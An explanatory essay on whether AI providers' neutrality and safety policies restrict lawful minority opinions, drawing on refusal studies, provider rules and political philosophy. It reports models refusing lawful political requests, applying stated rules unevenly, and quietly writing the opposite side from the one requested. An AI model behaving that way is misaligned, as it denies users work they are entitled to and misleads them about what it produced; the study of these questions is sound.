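# Whether AI Providers' Neutrality and Safety Policies Restrict Lawful Minority Viewpoints

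## Lawful minority viewpoints and how AI providers affect them

A lawful minority viewpoint is an opinion that few people in a population hold and that the law allows them to express. AI providers, the companies that train AI models and set the rules for their use, affect such opinions because people now use chatbots to write, search and argue. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI and found that all five publicly commit to free expression and viewpoint diversity. Providers also publish usage policies that prohibit certain uses of their models, and they train the models to refuse some requests. People disagree about whether all this makes unpopular but lawful opinions harder to express or find.

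A woman in Britain might ask a chatbot for a Facebook post arguing that the country should abolish its monarchy and spend the money on hospitals. Most Britons would rather keep the monarchy, but arguing against it is lawful. The chatbot may write the post or refuse. A softer response is hedging, in which it writes the post but adds warnings or opposing arguments she did not request. Another is avoidance, in which it writes something else on the subject, such as a short history of royal finances or even a post praising the King.

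SpeechMap, a volunteer project that asks models to write contentious speech, has collected about 569,000 responses from 269 models. Roughly 64% of the responses did what the request asked, 28% refused and 7% were evasive. These figures do not describe everyday use of a current chatbot, because the requests are contentious by design and the pool includes many old and weak models. Evasion is also hard to count. The project uses an AI model to classify the responses, and when it tested replacements, most of them agreed with the existing model on slightly under 80% of a sample. Evasive responses were the hardest to classify.

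Counting only refusals can miss cases where a model argues the opposite side from the one the user requested, without telling the user. Greene and Shapiro (2025), in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, turned news headlines into opinion questions and asked models for social media posts answering yes and posts answering no. The models refused none of the requests. Yet when asked for a "no" post, OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek each produced a "yes" post 22% of the time. When asked for a "yes" post, GPT produced a "no" post 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%.

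### Who decides what the chatbot writes

Several parties affect the result, and the woman in Britain sees none of them. The first is the provider, which selects the text the model learns from and then trains the model further to favour some kinds of answer over others. A tendency to refuse can therefore be part of the model itself.

The chatbot she is using may come from a different company, though. Banks, software firms and independent developers build products on models they did not train. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a 2026 study by the body that reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, points out that such businesses can add restrictions but may struggle to override those already in the model. Some added restrictions are unobjectionable. If her bank's customer-service assistant refuses her request, the refusal probably reflects the assistant's narrow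 job and has nothing to do with the monarchy.

The provider or the business also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A few lines in this prompt can greatly affect how often the model refuses. SpeechMap found that xAI's Grok 4 Fast, in its reasoning mode, fulfilled 77.5% of the project's requests. xAI then changed the system prompt to reduce refusals, and the model fulfilled 94.1% on a retest.

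A separate filter may run alongside the model. It usually relies on a classifier, a program that scores text for a category such as hate and triggers an action if the score exceeds a set threshold. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services offer such filters. The Oversight Board switched them off for its tests, so the refusals it recorded came from the models. A customer who leaves the filters on could see more refusals.

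Users also have some influence through the form of the request. In the same tests, most models refused protest flyers more often than satirical poems about the same authorities. Users generally cannot tell which layer blocked a request, and asking the model is little help because its explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. Outsiders cannot determine the cause from public documents either. The Future of Free Speech found that none of eight leading providers disclosed its training data, and concluded that outsiders could not distinguish safety measures from ideological positions or accidental bias.

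### Lawful in which country?

Lawful speech is expression that the law applying to the speaker does not forbid. The same statement can therefore be lawful in one place and unlawful in another, as the British example shows.

In April 2020 a Thai factory worker shared a Facebook post urging people to petition for a review of the monarchy's budget and to redirect the money to people affected by the COVID-19 pandemic. On 4 December 2026 a court sentenced him to three years in prison under Article 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code, as the activist blog Political Prisoners in Thailand reported in *Palace budget 112* (2026). Although he had not written the post, the judges held that forwarding it with a brief comment amounted to taking part in the offence, according to the advocacy site 112Watch in *Former Factory Worker Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison for Sharing Post* (2026). Article 112 sets a prison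 term of three to 15 years for anyone who "defames, insults or threatens" the king, the queen, the heir or the regent, as the human rights federation FIDH explains in *The unsayable* (2026). In Britain, it would be legal to post the same appeal about the British royal budget.

The US First Amendment protects some speech that many other democracies forbid, so "lawful" covers more in the United States than in those countries. A provider with users worldwide therefore has to decide, deliberately or by default, whose law its model will reflect.

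Models do not reliably follow the law of the speaker's own country, the obvious standard for whether a viewpoint is lawful. In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent requests from Australia to ten models, asking for flyers and poems that criticised leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of the requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They refused 34% of those about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, countries that actively punish criticism of authority. Asked for a flyer against the Thai king, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered that it could not produce content that violates lèse-majesté laws, although criticising him is not a crime in Australia.

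### Three meanings of "minority viewpoint"

People use the phrase "minority viewpoint" to mean three different things. Its plain meaning is an opinion that few people in the population concerned hold, such as the idea that a country should choose its parliament by lottery. Supporters of that idea belong to no particular ethnic or religious group, and governments do not jail them for it.

Others use "minority viewpoints" to mean the opinions of people who belong to a minority group, however many outsiders agree with them. A Sikh in Britain who says that employers should not discriminate by religion belongs to a small group but shares the view of most of the country. An opinion survey would not identify this person as at risk of being restricted, but a classifier that reacts to words about religion might still flag the message.

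"Minority viewpoint" can also mean an opinion that those in power dislike, even if it is popular. On 23 November 2026, a Thai appeals court upheld the conviction of the opposition lawmaker Rukchanok Srinork for defaming the monarchy in a social media post, which she denies writing. Her People's Party had finished second in that year's election (ABC News, *Thai court upholds royal defamation conviction for opposition lawmaker*, 2026). Criticism of the monarchy in Thailand extends well beyond a fringe, although not everyone who votes for a party agrees with everything its members post. The danger to critics comes from the state, however many of them there are.

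These meanings need to be kept apart because most of the evidence concerns widely held views. Greene and Shapiro observe that Americans have mostly debated free expression in AI in terms of left and right, while the concern elsewhere has mainly been about information that authoritarian governments disfavour. The American left and right are both very large groups, so a finding that a chatbot favours one of them, or treats them alike, is almost no evidence of how it treats someone who wants parliaments chosen by lottery. Research on authoritarian governments is more relevant, but it also often concerns opinions held by millions of people.

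### Speakers, readers and plain disagreement

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information and ideas. The treaty does not bind companies, but its wording separates the interests of speakers, who impart ideas, from those of readers, who seek or receive them. A chatbot can restrict speakers by refusing to help them write, and readers by withholding or slanting information. For example, it might answer a question about why republicans oppose the monarchy with only the case for keeping it.

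A test by The Future of Free Speech happens to divide along roughly this line. In August and September 2025 its researchers put 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models. Twenty-four asked for the arguments behind a position, which is mostly a reader's request. The other forty asked for Facebook posts, a speaker's request. The six models from American and French providers answered every one of the argument prompts. With the posts they parted ways:

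| Model | Arguments answered | Facebook posts written |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% |

On these prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 restricted users who wanted to express a view, but not those who wanted to read about one. Only the two Chinese models refused readers, always on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The researchers sent each prompt once, in English, and providers have released newer models since, so I would put more weight on the pattern than on the percentages.

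The two kinds of harm also differ in how easy they are to notice. A speaker knows when her request fails and can write the post herself or try another provider, but a reader may never notice that something is missing. The Inquirer's *AI chatbots might spread gov’t curbs on online speech* reports that scholars at American universities found US-built models vulnerable to foreign governments' controls when the models learn from non-English text that those governments have influenced. Someone who asks questions in only one language has no easy way to detect this influence.

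A chatbot does not restrict a viewpoint by disagreeing with it. If it writes the republican post and adds that many Britons value the monarchy, the woman has her post and can delete the addition. The Future of Free Speech accordingly counted responses with counterarguments as acceptances, and as refusals only if they contradicted the request. A reader who asks whether an unusual theory is true and is told that the evidence is against it is not restricted either. A model that adds rebuttals to one side's posts but not to the other's is harder to judge, because each response alone is only disagreement and the slant appears only when someone compares many of them.

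### A general rule or a targeted opinion

The chatbot might refuse to write the post against the monarchy because of a general rule that affects some groups more than others. For example, a provider might forbid all material for street protests because it fears that someone will get hurt. Such a rule applies regardless of opinion, but it places a heavier burden on people who are out of power and have few other ways to be heard. Alternatively, the refusal might come from a rule or habit that targets opinions, in which case the model would write praise of the monarchy but not attacks on it. A model can pick up such a habit from its training text without anyone intending it.

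The Oversight Board's results give some support to both explanations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 23% of the requests to criticise authorities in the permissive countries and 24% in the restrictive ones, which is consistent with general caution about political material. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% in the permissive countries and 59% in the restrictive ones. A general rule could still explain that gap if it concerned danger to users, which is greater where governments jail their critics. Claude Opus 4 mentioned that such material might put people at risk when it declined to write a flyer against the Chinese government. But danger to users does not easily explain the results for Taiwan. It has robust protections for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, with the two Claude models refusing most often.

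Some models also applied their stated rules unevenly. They refused to criticise Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, citing a rule against criticising named leaders, but wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III. This suggests that the rule was not the real reason for the refusals, but the Oversight Board says it could not determine the cause. Greene and Shapiro more readily attribute such behaviour to the companies, reasoning that large commercial models are probably trained on similar text, so differences between them must come largely from design choices. That is plausible, but a company can choose to make its model cautious about politics in general without choosing which opinions to disfavour.

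The comparison between countries also has a gap, because the Oversight Board asked only for flyers and poems against the authorities. A model that refuses to write a hostile flyer about the Thai king may be restricting an opinion, or it may be avoiding the subject and would refuse a flattering flyer too. Telling these apart requires pairs of prompts that differ only in the side they take.

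## What providers' written rules promise and forbid

Some refusals follow rules that the provider has published, which can help show what the company intended. Providers make promises about how their models will handle political questions and list things that customers may not do. The prohibitions are generally firmer and bind more people.

### Promises of neutrality

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the section "Seek the truth together", OpenAI tells the model not to steer users toward any agenda of its own, including by leaving out certain viewpoints or refusing to discuss a controversial subject. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should normally explain the laws and the range of moral views without taking a side. It should, however, take a side on fundamental violations of human rights,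 such as slavery.

A user can also ask for only one side of an issue, and OpenAI wants the model to argue for it in most cases, wherever it falls on the spectrum of opinion. Its examples include arguing for a ban on buildings above three storeys and for the claim that Stalin was a good leader. In the approved answer about Stalin, the model first notes that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths, so OpenAI accepts some hedging in a good response.

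Under the Model Spec, when a subject has several sides, the model should describe the "significant" views and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Someone who asks how a country might choose its parliament should therefore expect a lot about elections and little or nothing about lotteries. This is partly unavoidable, because no answer can cover every idea. But the instruction does not specify whose acceptance counts. Republicanism, for example, is a minority opinion in Britain but the established system in France. Users who already know about lotteries can still ask for the full case for them, but those who have never heard of the idea may not learn that it is an option.

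This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the neutrality principle in either. The August revision clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, which could affect users whose unusual opinions rest on disputed facts. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeated the company's commitment to keep ChatGPT objective by default.

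Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists six behaviours that the company wants from its model, Claude:

- It should not volunteer political opinions, and should lean towards balanced information.
- It should be accurate and comprehensive on any topic.
- It should give "the best case for most viewpoints" when a user asks for it.
- It should try to represent several perspectives where people lack an empirical or moral consensus.
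- It should prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones.
- It should engage respectfully with a range of perspectives and generally avoid unrequested judgment or persuasion.

The promise of a best case sets a demanding standard, because Anthropic wants Claude to pass what it calls the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing a view in terms that its own supporters would recognise and endorse. However, the promise covers only "most" viewpoints, and the list does not identify the exceptions. The promise of several perspectives applies only where there is no consensus, so a reader who asks about a subject on which nearly everyone agrees has no assurance of hearing from the few who disagree.

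Google, Meta and xAI have made broader commitments. In The Future of Free Speech's review, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) scored each company's stated commitment to free expression and viewpoint diversity. Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI received five points out of six, Anthropic four, France's Mistral AI none, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba minus two. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also pledged to align with international human rights law.

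Much of this language assumes a political spectrum with two ends. Anthropic, for instance, has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A model could satisfy that instruction and still dismiss every proposal that neither conservatives nor liberals support.

### Rules on hate, extremism and politics

OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits the model from producing hateful content about protected groups, including slurs, insults and dehumanising language. For example, the model should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians into camps. The rule applies whether or not the user's country forbids such content, so it can restrict lawful speech. The rule on extremism is narrower. It covers only agendas that promote violence, so it does not apply to someone who wants to abolish parliament by peaceful means.

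Both rules allow factual and critical discussion. OpenAI also makes an exception for text that the user supplies, reasoning that the user already has the content. The model should generally translate, summarise or correct such text even if it would refuse to write it from scratch. A person with a hateful but lawful opinion can therefore have the model correct the grammar of a leaflet but not write it for them.

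OpenAI's rules on political persuasion depend more on the audience than on the opinion. The model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech addresses the general public, but it must not write material designed to manipulate the views of a particular person or demographic group. It could therefore write the post against the monarchy for the British woman from the previous section. But OpenAI's examples include a refusal to write posts that would stir anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Great Britain by playing on their economic worries. The model would probably refuse her too if she wanted her post to influence that age group in the same way.

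Customers must also follow OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 20 November 2026. These forbid harassment, defamation, "hate-based violence", deceit, political campaigning and lobbying, among many other things. They do not ban hate speech or misinformation by name. *Usage policies* (2025) already banned deceit and campaigning.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* ban political messages only if they advocate for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure and are produced or distributed at scale. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver or to think up slogans, but not to generate campaign emails, tailor messages to groups of voters or run a public chatbot. These limits apply to every user, including people with no official campaign role. OpenAI's stated reason is that the public, civil society and governments need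 more time to adapt to AI.

### Whom the rules bind

Anthropic's six behaviours describe what it wants from Claude on its own platforms. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that businesses that build products on Claude through its application programming interface (API) do not have to follow them. These customers may configure Claude to reflect their own values, so the promise of even-handedness does not extend to their products, but they must still comply with the prohibitions in Anthropic's usage policy.

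OpenAI reaches a similar result by ranking its instructions. "Root" rules rank highest, and nobody outside the company can override them. Instructions from OpenAI's system messages, from developers and from users come next, in that order. "Guidelines" rank lowest, and even hints in the context can override them. The rules against hateful content, violent extremism and targeted political manipulation are root rules. The instructions to be objective and to argue any side on request have only user-level rank, so developers and users can both change them. The instruction that no topic is off limits is a guideline.

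This flexibility can help a small movement. Supporters of parliaments chosen by lottery could build a chatbot that argues their case, just as the developer in OpenAI's own example instructs the model to oppose affirmative action. It is less good for readers because, as OpenAI acknowledges of its example, the end user may not know that the developer has changed the default. But if the lottery proposal came to a referendum, the campaigning rules would forbid its supporters from offering the same chatbot to voters.

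The promises do not guarantee behaviour even in the providers' own products. OpenAI calls its Model Spec partly a target for future behaviour and says its models do not yet follow it perfectly (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, measured how well models adhered to their providers' written rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% against Anthropic's constitution, a set of principles for Claude. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on some of them, including the rule against political manipulation. The audit's main scores came from models judging their own responses, which may have inflated the results. The scores are also out of date, since both models are old and Anthropic replaced that constitution in January 2026.

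### Where promises and prohibitions collide

If a parent asked Claude for the strongest case that their town should stop adding fluoride to its drinking water, Anthropic's documents would support either writing it or refusing. Anthropic promises the best case for most viewpoints, but its usage policy, as Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues quoted it in 2025, also forbade false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues. A strong case for one side plays down the evidence for the other, so it can mislead people even if every sentence is true. The quoted policy gave no way to tell advocacy from misleading content.

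Rules of this kind probably restrict minority opinions more than mainstream ones. Someone who defends the consensus on fluoride can leave out as much as someone who disputes it, but few people will call the defense misleading.

One of the traits that Anthropic has used in training is that Claude should not generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". Almost any persuasive essay is meant to alter someone's views, so what the rule forbids depends on what "unduly" means. Anthropic describes the traits as experimental and regularly revises them.

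OpenAI avoids some conflicts between neutrality and its prohibitions by building the prohibitions into its definition of bias. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens by stating that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. It counts refusing a political request as a form of bias, but only if the refusal lacks "a valid justification under the Model Spec". If a rule in the Model Spec blocks a lawful opinion, the refusal is therefore not bias by this definition. This makes OpenAI's position consistent, but it also means that testing ChatGPT against the promise of neutrality cannot reveal whether a prohibition is itself slanted.

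The campaigning rules are unclear in a different way. The post against the monarchy is not campaigning as OpenAI defines it, because it does not concern a candidate, party or ballot measure. If Britain called a referendum on the monarchy, the same post would advocate for one side of a ballot measure, and the woman would have to work out whether a single post counts as "scaled" messaging. It seems not to under OpenAI's definition, but the company's list of prohibited uses includes "posts" and "comments" without giving a number. She might also wonder whether a letter to her member of parliament is lobbying, which OpenAI prohibits but does not define on the same page.

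### The human rights test

International human rights law offers a way to judge such rules. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects free expression but also allows some restrictions on it. A restriction has to meet three requirements:

- **Legality.** The law must set out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve one of a short list of purposes: protecting other people's rights or reputations, public health, morals, public order or national security.
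- **Necessity and proportionality.** It must be the least intrusive way to achieve the aim, and the cost to expression must not be excessive.

If a provider banned "disrespectful content about heads of state", the ban would have difficulty meeting the legality requirement, because a user could not tell whether a call to abolish the monarchy is disrespectful. The provider might say it aims to protect reputations, which is a legitimate aim. But a ban on false accusations would do that while restricting much less speech, so the broader ban would fail the necessity requirement.

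Article 20 of the same treaty prohibits advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations document, explains how to reconcile this prohibition with free expression. It distinguishes between criminal speech, speech that may justify only civil or administrative penalties, and speech that is intolerant or uncivil but should carry no legal penalty. Under the plan, a court deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime should consider the social and political context, the speaker's status, the intent to incite an audience against a group, the content and form of the speech, how widely it spreads, and how likely and imminent the harm is.

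A chatbot can assess few of the Rabat factors. It can read a request for a hostile leaflet, but it usually does not know whether the user is a government minister or a student, or whether anyone else will see the leaflet. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues acknowledge that it remains uncertain how the standards apply to chatbot conversations, which are often private. The factors are therefore more useful for checking whether a provider's rule is too broad than for deciding what a model should do with each request.

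### How eight providers did

In their October 2025 report, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues applied the Article 19 test to the terms and usage policies of eight providers. They accepted a detailed public policy in place of a law. For hate speech, they asked whether each policy identified the protected groups, the reason for the restriction, the kinds of hate it covered and any exempt users, such as journalists. For disinformation, they looked for a definition and a specific harm. They then looked for a legitimate aim and for signs that the company had weighed the restriction against the harm it could do to expression.

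No company with such rules stated a legitimate aim that covered them. None gave a sufficiently specific reason for restricting hate speech, exempted particular users clearly, or identified the harm behind all of its disinformation rules. The companies differed on the other questions:

| Provider | Protected groups defined | Kinds of hate described | Disinformation defined | Signs of weighing the cost |
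|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | No such rules | No such rules | No such rules | No such rules |

Only Mistral AI gave a closed list of protected groups (race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste), though a similar list in its terms of service ended with "etc." Anthropic's list ended with "any other identifying trait", which could include almost anything. Google told users not to engage in hatred or hate speech, while DeepSeek prohibited content that was "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar". A user with an unpopular opinion can't easily tell whether a ban on offensive content covers it, since many people may find the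 opinion itself offensive. On this point, the researchers quote a warning from a 1996 United Nations human rights case that Article 19 is no "license to prohibit unpopular speech".

Several of the passes in the table are generous, as the researchers admit, and those in the last column are the weakest. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI passed there because they had published evidence of trying to reduce refusals or support a range of viewpoints. Meta, for instance, reported that its Llama 4 model refused under 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier model. This shows that Meta monitors refusals, but not that it needed its ban on hate speech or considered a milder alternative.

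xAI had no rules on hate speech or disinformation to assess. Its terms warned users that the service might produce coarse language and crude humour, and asked them to respect the model's guardrails and not to mislead people about the source of its outputs. With 11 points out of 16, it had the highest score for terms and policies. A company that writes no restriction cannot fail a test of written restrictions, though, and xAI's users could not learn from its terms what those guardrails were.

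The scores are also a poor guide to what the models did. Anthropic's policies scored seven points, the second-highest score, while Mistral AI's scored only four. Yet in the same researchers' prompting experiment, Mistral's model wrote far more of the requested Facebook posts than Anthropic's did. A vague rule gives a company room to restrict lawful opinions, but the company might not use it.

### Business reasons for stricter rules

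Companies can reply that the test is meant for governments. A state that bans an opinion can imprison people for it, while a provider only declines to help. The provider may also have good commercial reasons for declining, since customers may leave a service that writes insults about their religion and regulators may investigate it. OpenAI lists protection from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that companies may shape their own services and that such incentives make strict rules understandable.

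They answer that under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid infringing people's rights even though the treaty does not bind them. They also cite Irene Khan, the UN expert on freedom of expression, who argues that companies can better resist government pressure to remove lawful speech if they base their rules on human rights.

The business argument is a reasonable defence of strict rules but a poor defence of vague ones, because a provider can say that it wants to protect its reputation and still specify which groups and kinds of content it means. The argument also gives people with rare opinions little reason to feel reassured, since a company worried about its reputation will pay attention to what most customers tolerate and will lose very little business by refusing a view that almost nobody holds.

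### What has changed since the review

The researchers collected the policies in May and June 2025, and OpenAI has since rewritten its own. The earlier version prohibited misinformation without defining it. The current version bans hate-based violence and deceit, which it also leaves undefined. It no longer names misinformation or hate speech in general, so the findings on the old wording no longer apply. It also gives a reason for each group of bans, such as everyone's right to safety and security. This comes closer to stating a legitimate aim, although a single sentence is the only justification given for bans on everything from threats to gambling.

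The model can refuse to write content that the usage policy no longer forbids, even when the user complies with every published condition of use. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI still instructs the model to refuse hateful content, and the list of protected groups there ends with "etc."

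## What neutrality means and which opinions it covers

A model can be neutral in one sense and not in another. These senses come mostly from political philosophers, who have asked whether a state may favour one idea of how to live, such as a religion, over others. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI developers and concludes that no model can be completely neutral about politics.

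### Aim, treatment and effect

A policy has neutrality of aim if the people who make it do not intend to favour any view. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls described this sense of neutrality, in which a state does nothing intended to promote one "comprehensive doctrine" over another. A comprehensive doctrine is a person's whole outlook on life and on right and wrong.

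Neutrality of effect is more demanding, because the policy must leave all views equally well off. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people are neutral between two parties only if they help or hinder both equally. A state would then have to give everyone "an equal prospect" of realising whatever idea of the good life they choose, according to a passage quoted in Lehning's *Liberalism and Capabilities* (1990). Raz did not believe any state could do this. Rawls also gave up on equal effects, calling them "undoubtedly impossible" in a remark quoted in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025).

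The political theorist Alan Patten added neutrality of treatment in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). A state meets this standard if its policies accommodate rival views equally, regardless of the policies' motives or results.

Patten illustrates the difference with a public field. A local authority that used to ban team sports there now lets any group book it. Many people want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket. Everyone has the same right to the field, so the treatment is neutral. But the effect is unequal, because the softball players get their games while the cricketers still can't find enough people for a match. If the authority instead reserved the field for softball because it expected more income from fees, its aim would be neutral, since it has nothing against cricket, but its treatment would not. Patten's own example of this second point is a state that gives the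 majority's church privileges only to strengthen the state's authority.

Similarly, a chatbot that writes an equally good essay for any way of choosing a parliament treats supporters of elections and of lotteries the same, even if the lottery idea stays obscure because hardly anyone asks for the essay. If the provider blocks essays against elections because it fears bad publicity, it treats supporters of lotteries worse, even if it doesn't want to harm their idea.

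### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that neutrality is impossible in theory and, for now, in practice.

On one view, nobody can respond to a political topic without taking a position. Even a commitment to neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. Someone who thinks the state should enforce one religion may not share those values, so a chatbot that discusses every faith politely has taken a side against that person.

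Patten answers this well by pointing out that people often choose to be neutral for non-neutral reasons. The United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. Its motive favors Sweden, but it is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. In the same way, a provider that values open debate can give monarchists and republicans equal help. Fisher and colleagues partly agree, since they allow that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the underlying values. Someone who rejects open debate still has a complaint, but most people with unusual opinions do not reject it.

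Fisher and colleagues argue that moving to the political centre does not achieve neutrality, because moderate views are political views too. Iwasa (2010) makes a related point with a numerical example in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. Suppose two citizens want different amounts of something the state supplies, one −4 units and the other 6. The state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is five units from each preference. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, supplying 1 favours that citizen, and no other amount is equally far from all three preferences. With millions of citizens, the chance that a neutral amount exists is almost zero.

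This argument counts against neutrality understood as compromise, but a chatbot does not always have to compromise. It can write a separate essay for each of the three citizens, just as a printer can produce leaflets for all three, without finding a number between their demands. The argument is much stronger when the model must give everyone the same answer. If a user asks for the best rate of income tax, or for a 300-word summary of a debate, the model has to choose a rate or decide how much space each side gets.

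Fisher and colleagues also argue that doing nothing favours the stronger side. Iwasa recounts an example by the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. The older and stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally.

Raz replied that the father in this example is neutral but unfair. Someone who wants the weaker child to have a real chance should ask the father to be fair, not neutral. The example therefore rules out defining neutrality as equal effects, but not as equal treatment.

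It is also unclear when doing nothing counts as hindering someone. Raz imagined a war between Somalia and Ethiopia in which Uruguay, which had no ties to either country, could supply something that only one of them lacked. If withholding it hinders that country, Uruguay must supply it to remain neutral. But most people would say that starting to supply one side during a war breaks neutrality. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that whether Uruguay hinders either country depends on what the two could reasonably expect, and that it hindered neither because neither had counted on its help.

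Iwasa objects that reasonable expectations vary with people's assumptions. This is a difficulty for chatbots because expectations of them have changed quickly. In 2015 nobody could expect a machine to write a decent political leaflet, but a person who pays for a writing assistant today can, so a refusal denies them something they had reason to expect.

The last theoretical claim is that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and outsiders can't see a decision-maker's true intentions. But a judge may be impartial even if nobody can prove it, so this claim doesn't show that neutrality is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that some philosophers avoid the problem of hidden motives by judging the reasons that officials give in public. That standard is easier to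 check, but a state can still give a neutral reason for privileging one church. Neutrality of treatment is easier to observe, because testers can compare a model's responses to opposing requests.

The practical argument is that people write the training text and rate the responses, and both groups have biases. Models also respond partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer. Fisher and colleagues call removing bias an unsolved research problem, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. Random variation is also less serious than it sounds. Just as a fair coin can land on heads three times in a row, a model can give a few slanted answers without being biased overall.

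*Justice After Identity* (2026) is more hopeful about models. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. The paper suggests that a language model could in principle come closer to this than a human can, because it has no fixed material standpoint. But a model with no class or religion of its own has still learned from text written by people who have both. Critics have also questioned Rawls's procedure itself. Patten quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought it already assumed a liberal, individualistic idea of the good life.

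The objections do little to undermine equal treatment, but equal effects and a neutral midpoint remain unachievable. Fisher and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and argue that developers should try to approximate it. Iwasa, however, reads Raz's book as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality.

An approximation can also go wrong. In Iwasa's example, three citizens want −4, 1 and 6. If the state supplied 1,000, it would be almost equally far from what each citizen wants (1,004, 999 and 994 units away), even though none of them wants 1,000.

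### Four ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality, four of which apply most directly to how a model handles a request. In the definitions below, M is the model, x is the request and M(x) is the response. The last column lists the qualities that the researchers marked as missing from each technique.

| Technique | Definition | In words | Missing qualities |
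|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | The response has no content. | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k | The response differs in meaning from a direct answer, y*, by more than a chosen amount, k. | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The response contains all m reasonable viewpoints. | Safety, clarity |
| Uniform neutrality | M(x∣K) ≈ M(x∣L) | The response stays about the same whether the facts about the user or topic are K or L. | User control |

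The other four techniques are labelling slanted responses, publishing a model's general biases, matching the model's bias to the user's, and having many models with different biases.

The researchers rated all four techniques in the table as fair, by which they mean that each treats all viewpoints impartially. But each can fail someone with an uncommon opinion, such as a campaigner who wants an article arguing that members of parliament should be chosen by lottery.

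A provider might refuse all requests for such articles, including those that defend elections. This treats the two sides alike, but established parties have speechwriters and contacts at newspapers, while the lottery campaign may consist of a few volunteers. The refusal could leave them without the only skilled help they can afford. Fisher and colleagues raise a related worry that refusals could prevent members of a minority group from learning what their rights are.

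However, they did not measure who loses most from refusals, and that may depend on what the model refuses. Large parties could use a chatbot to produce far more material than a few volunteers could. A ban on mass-produced messages might therefore protect a small campaign from being drowned out, even though a ban on single articles would hurt it.

Another weakness of the definition of refusal is that it describes one response at a time. A model that refuses only requests for articles in favour of lotteries also satisfies M(x) = ∅ each time it refuses. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that one-sided refusals can make a model biased overall.

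In the researchers' example of avoidance, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies that school education serves students between the ages of 5 and 18. A larger k makes the response safer but also more likely to frustrate the user. Users can read a position into even a bare fact. If the model replies that schools currently receive 30% of the budget, the user may take this as approval of the figure.

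This kind of avoidance probably harms unusual proposals more than familiar ones. If a reader asks how a country should choose its parliament, a safe and related fact is that democracies hold elections. An answer giving that fact doesn't recommend elections, but it covers only the existing system.

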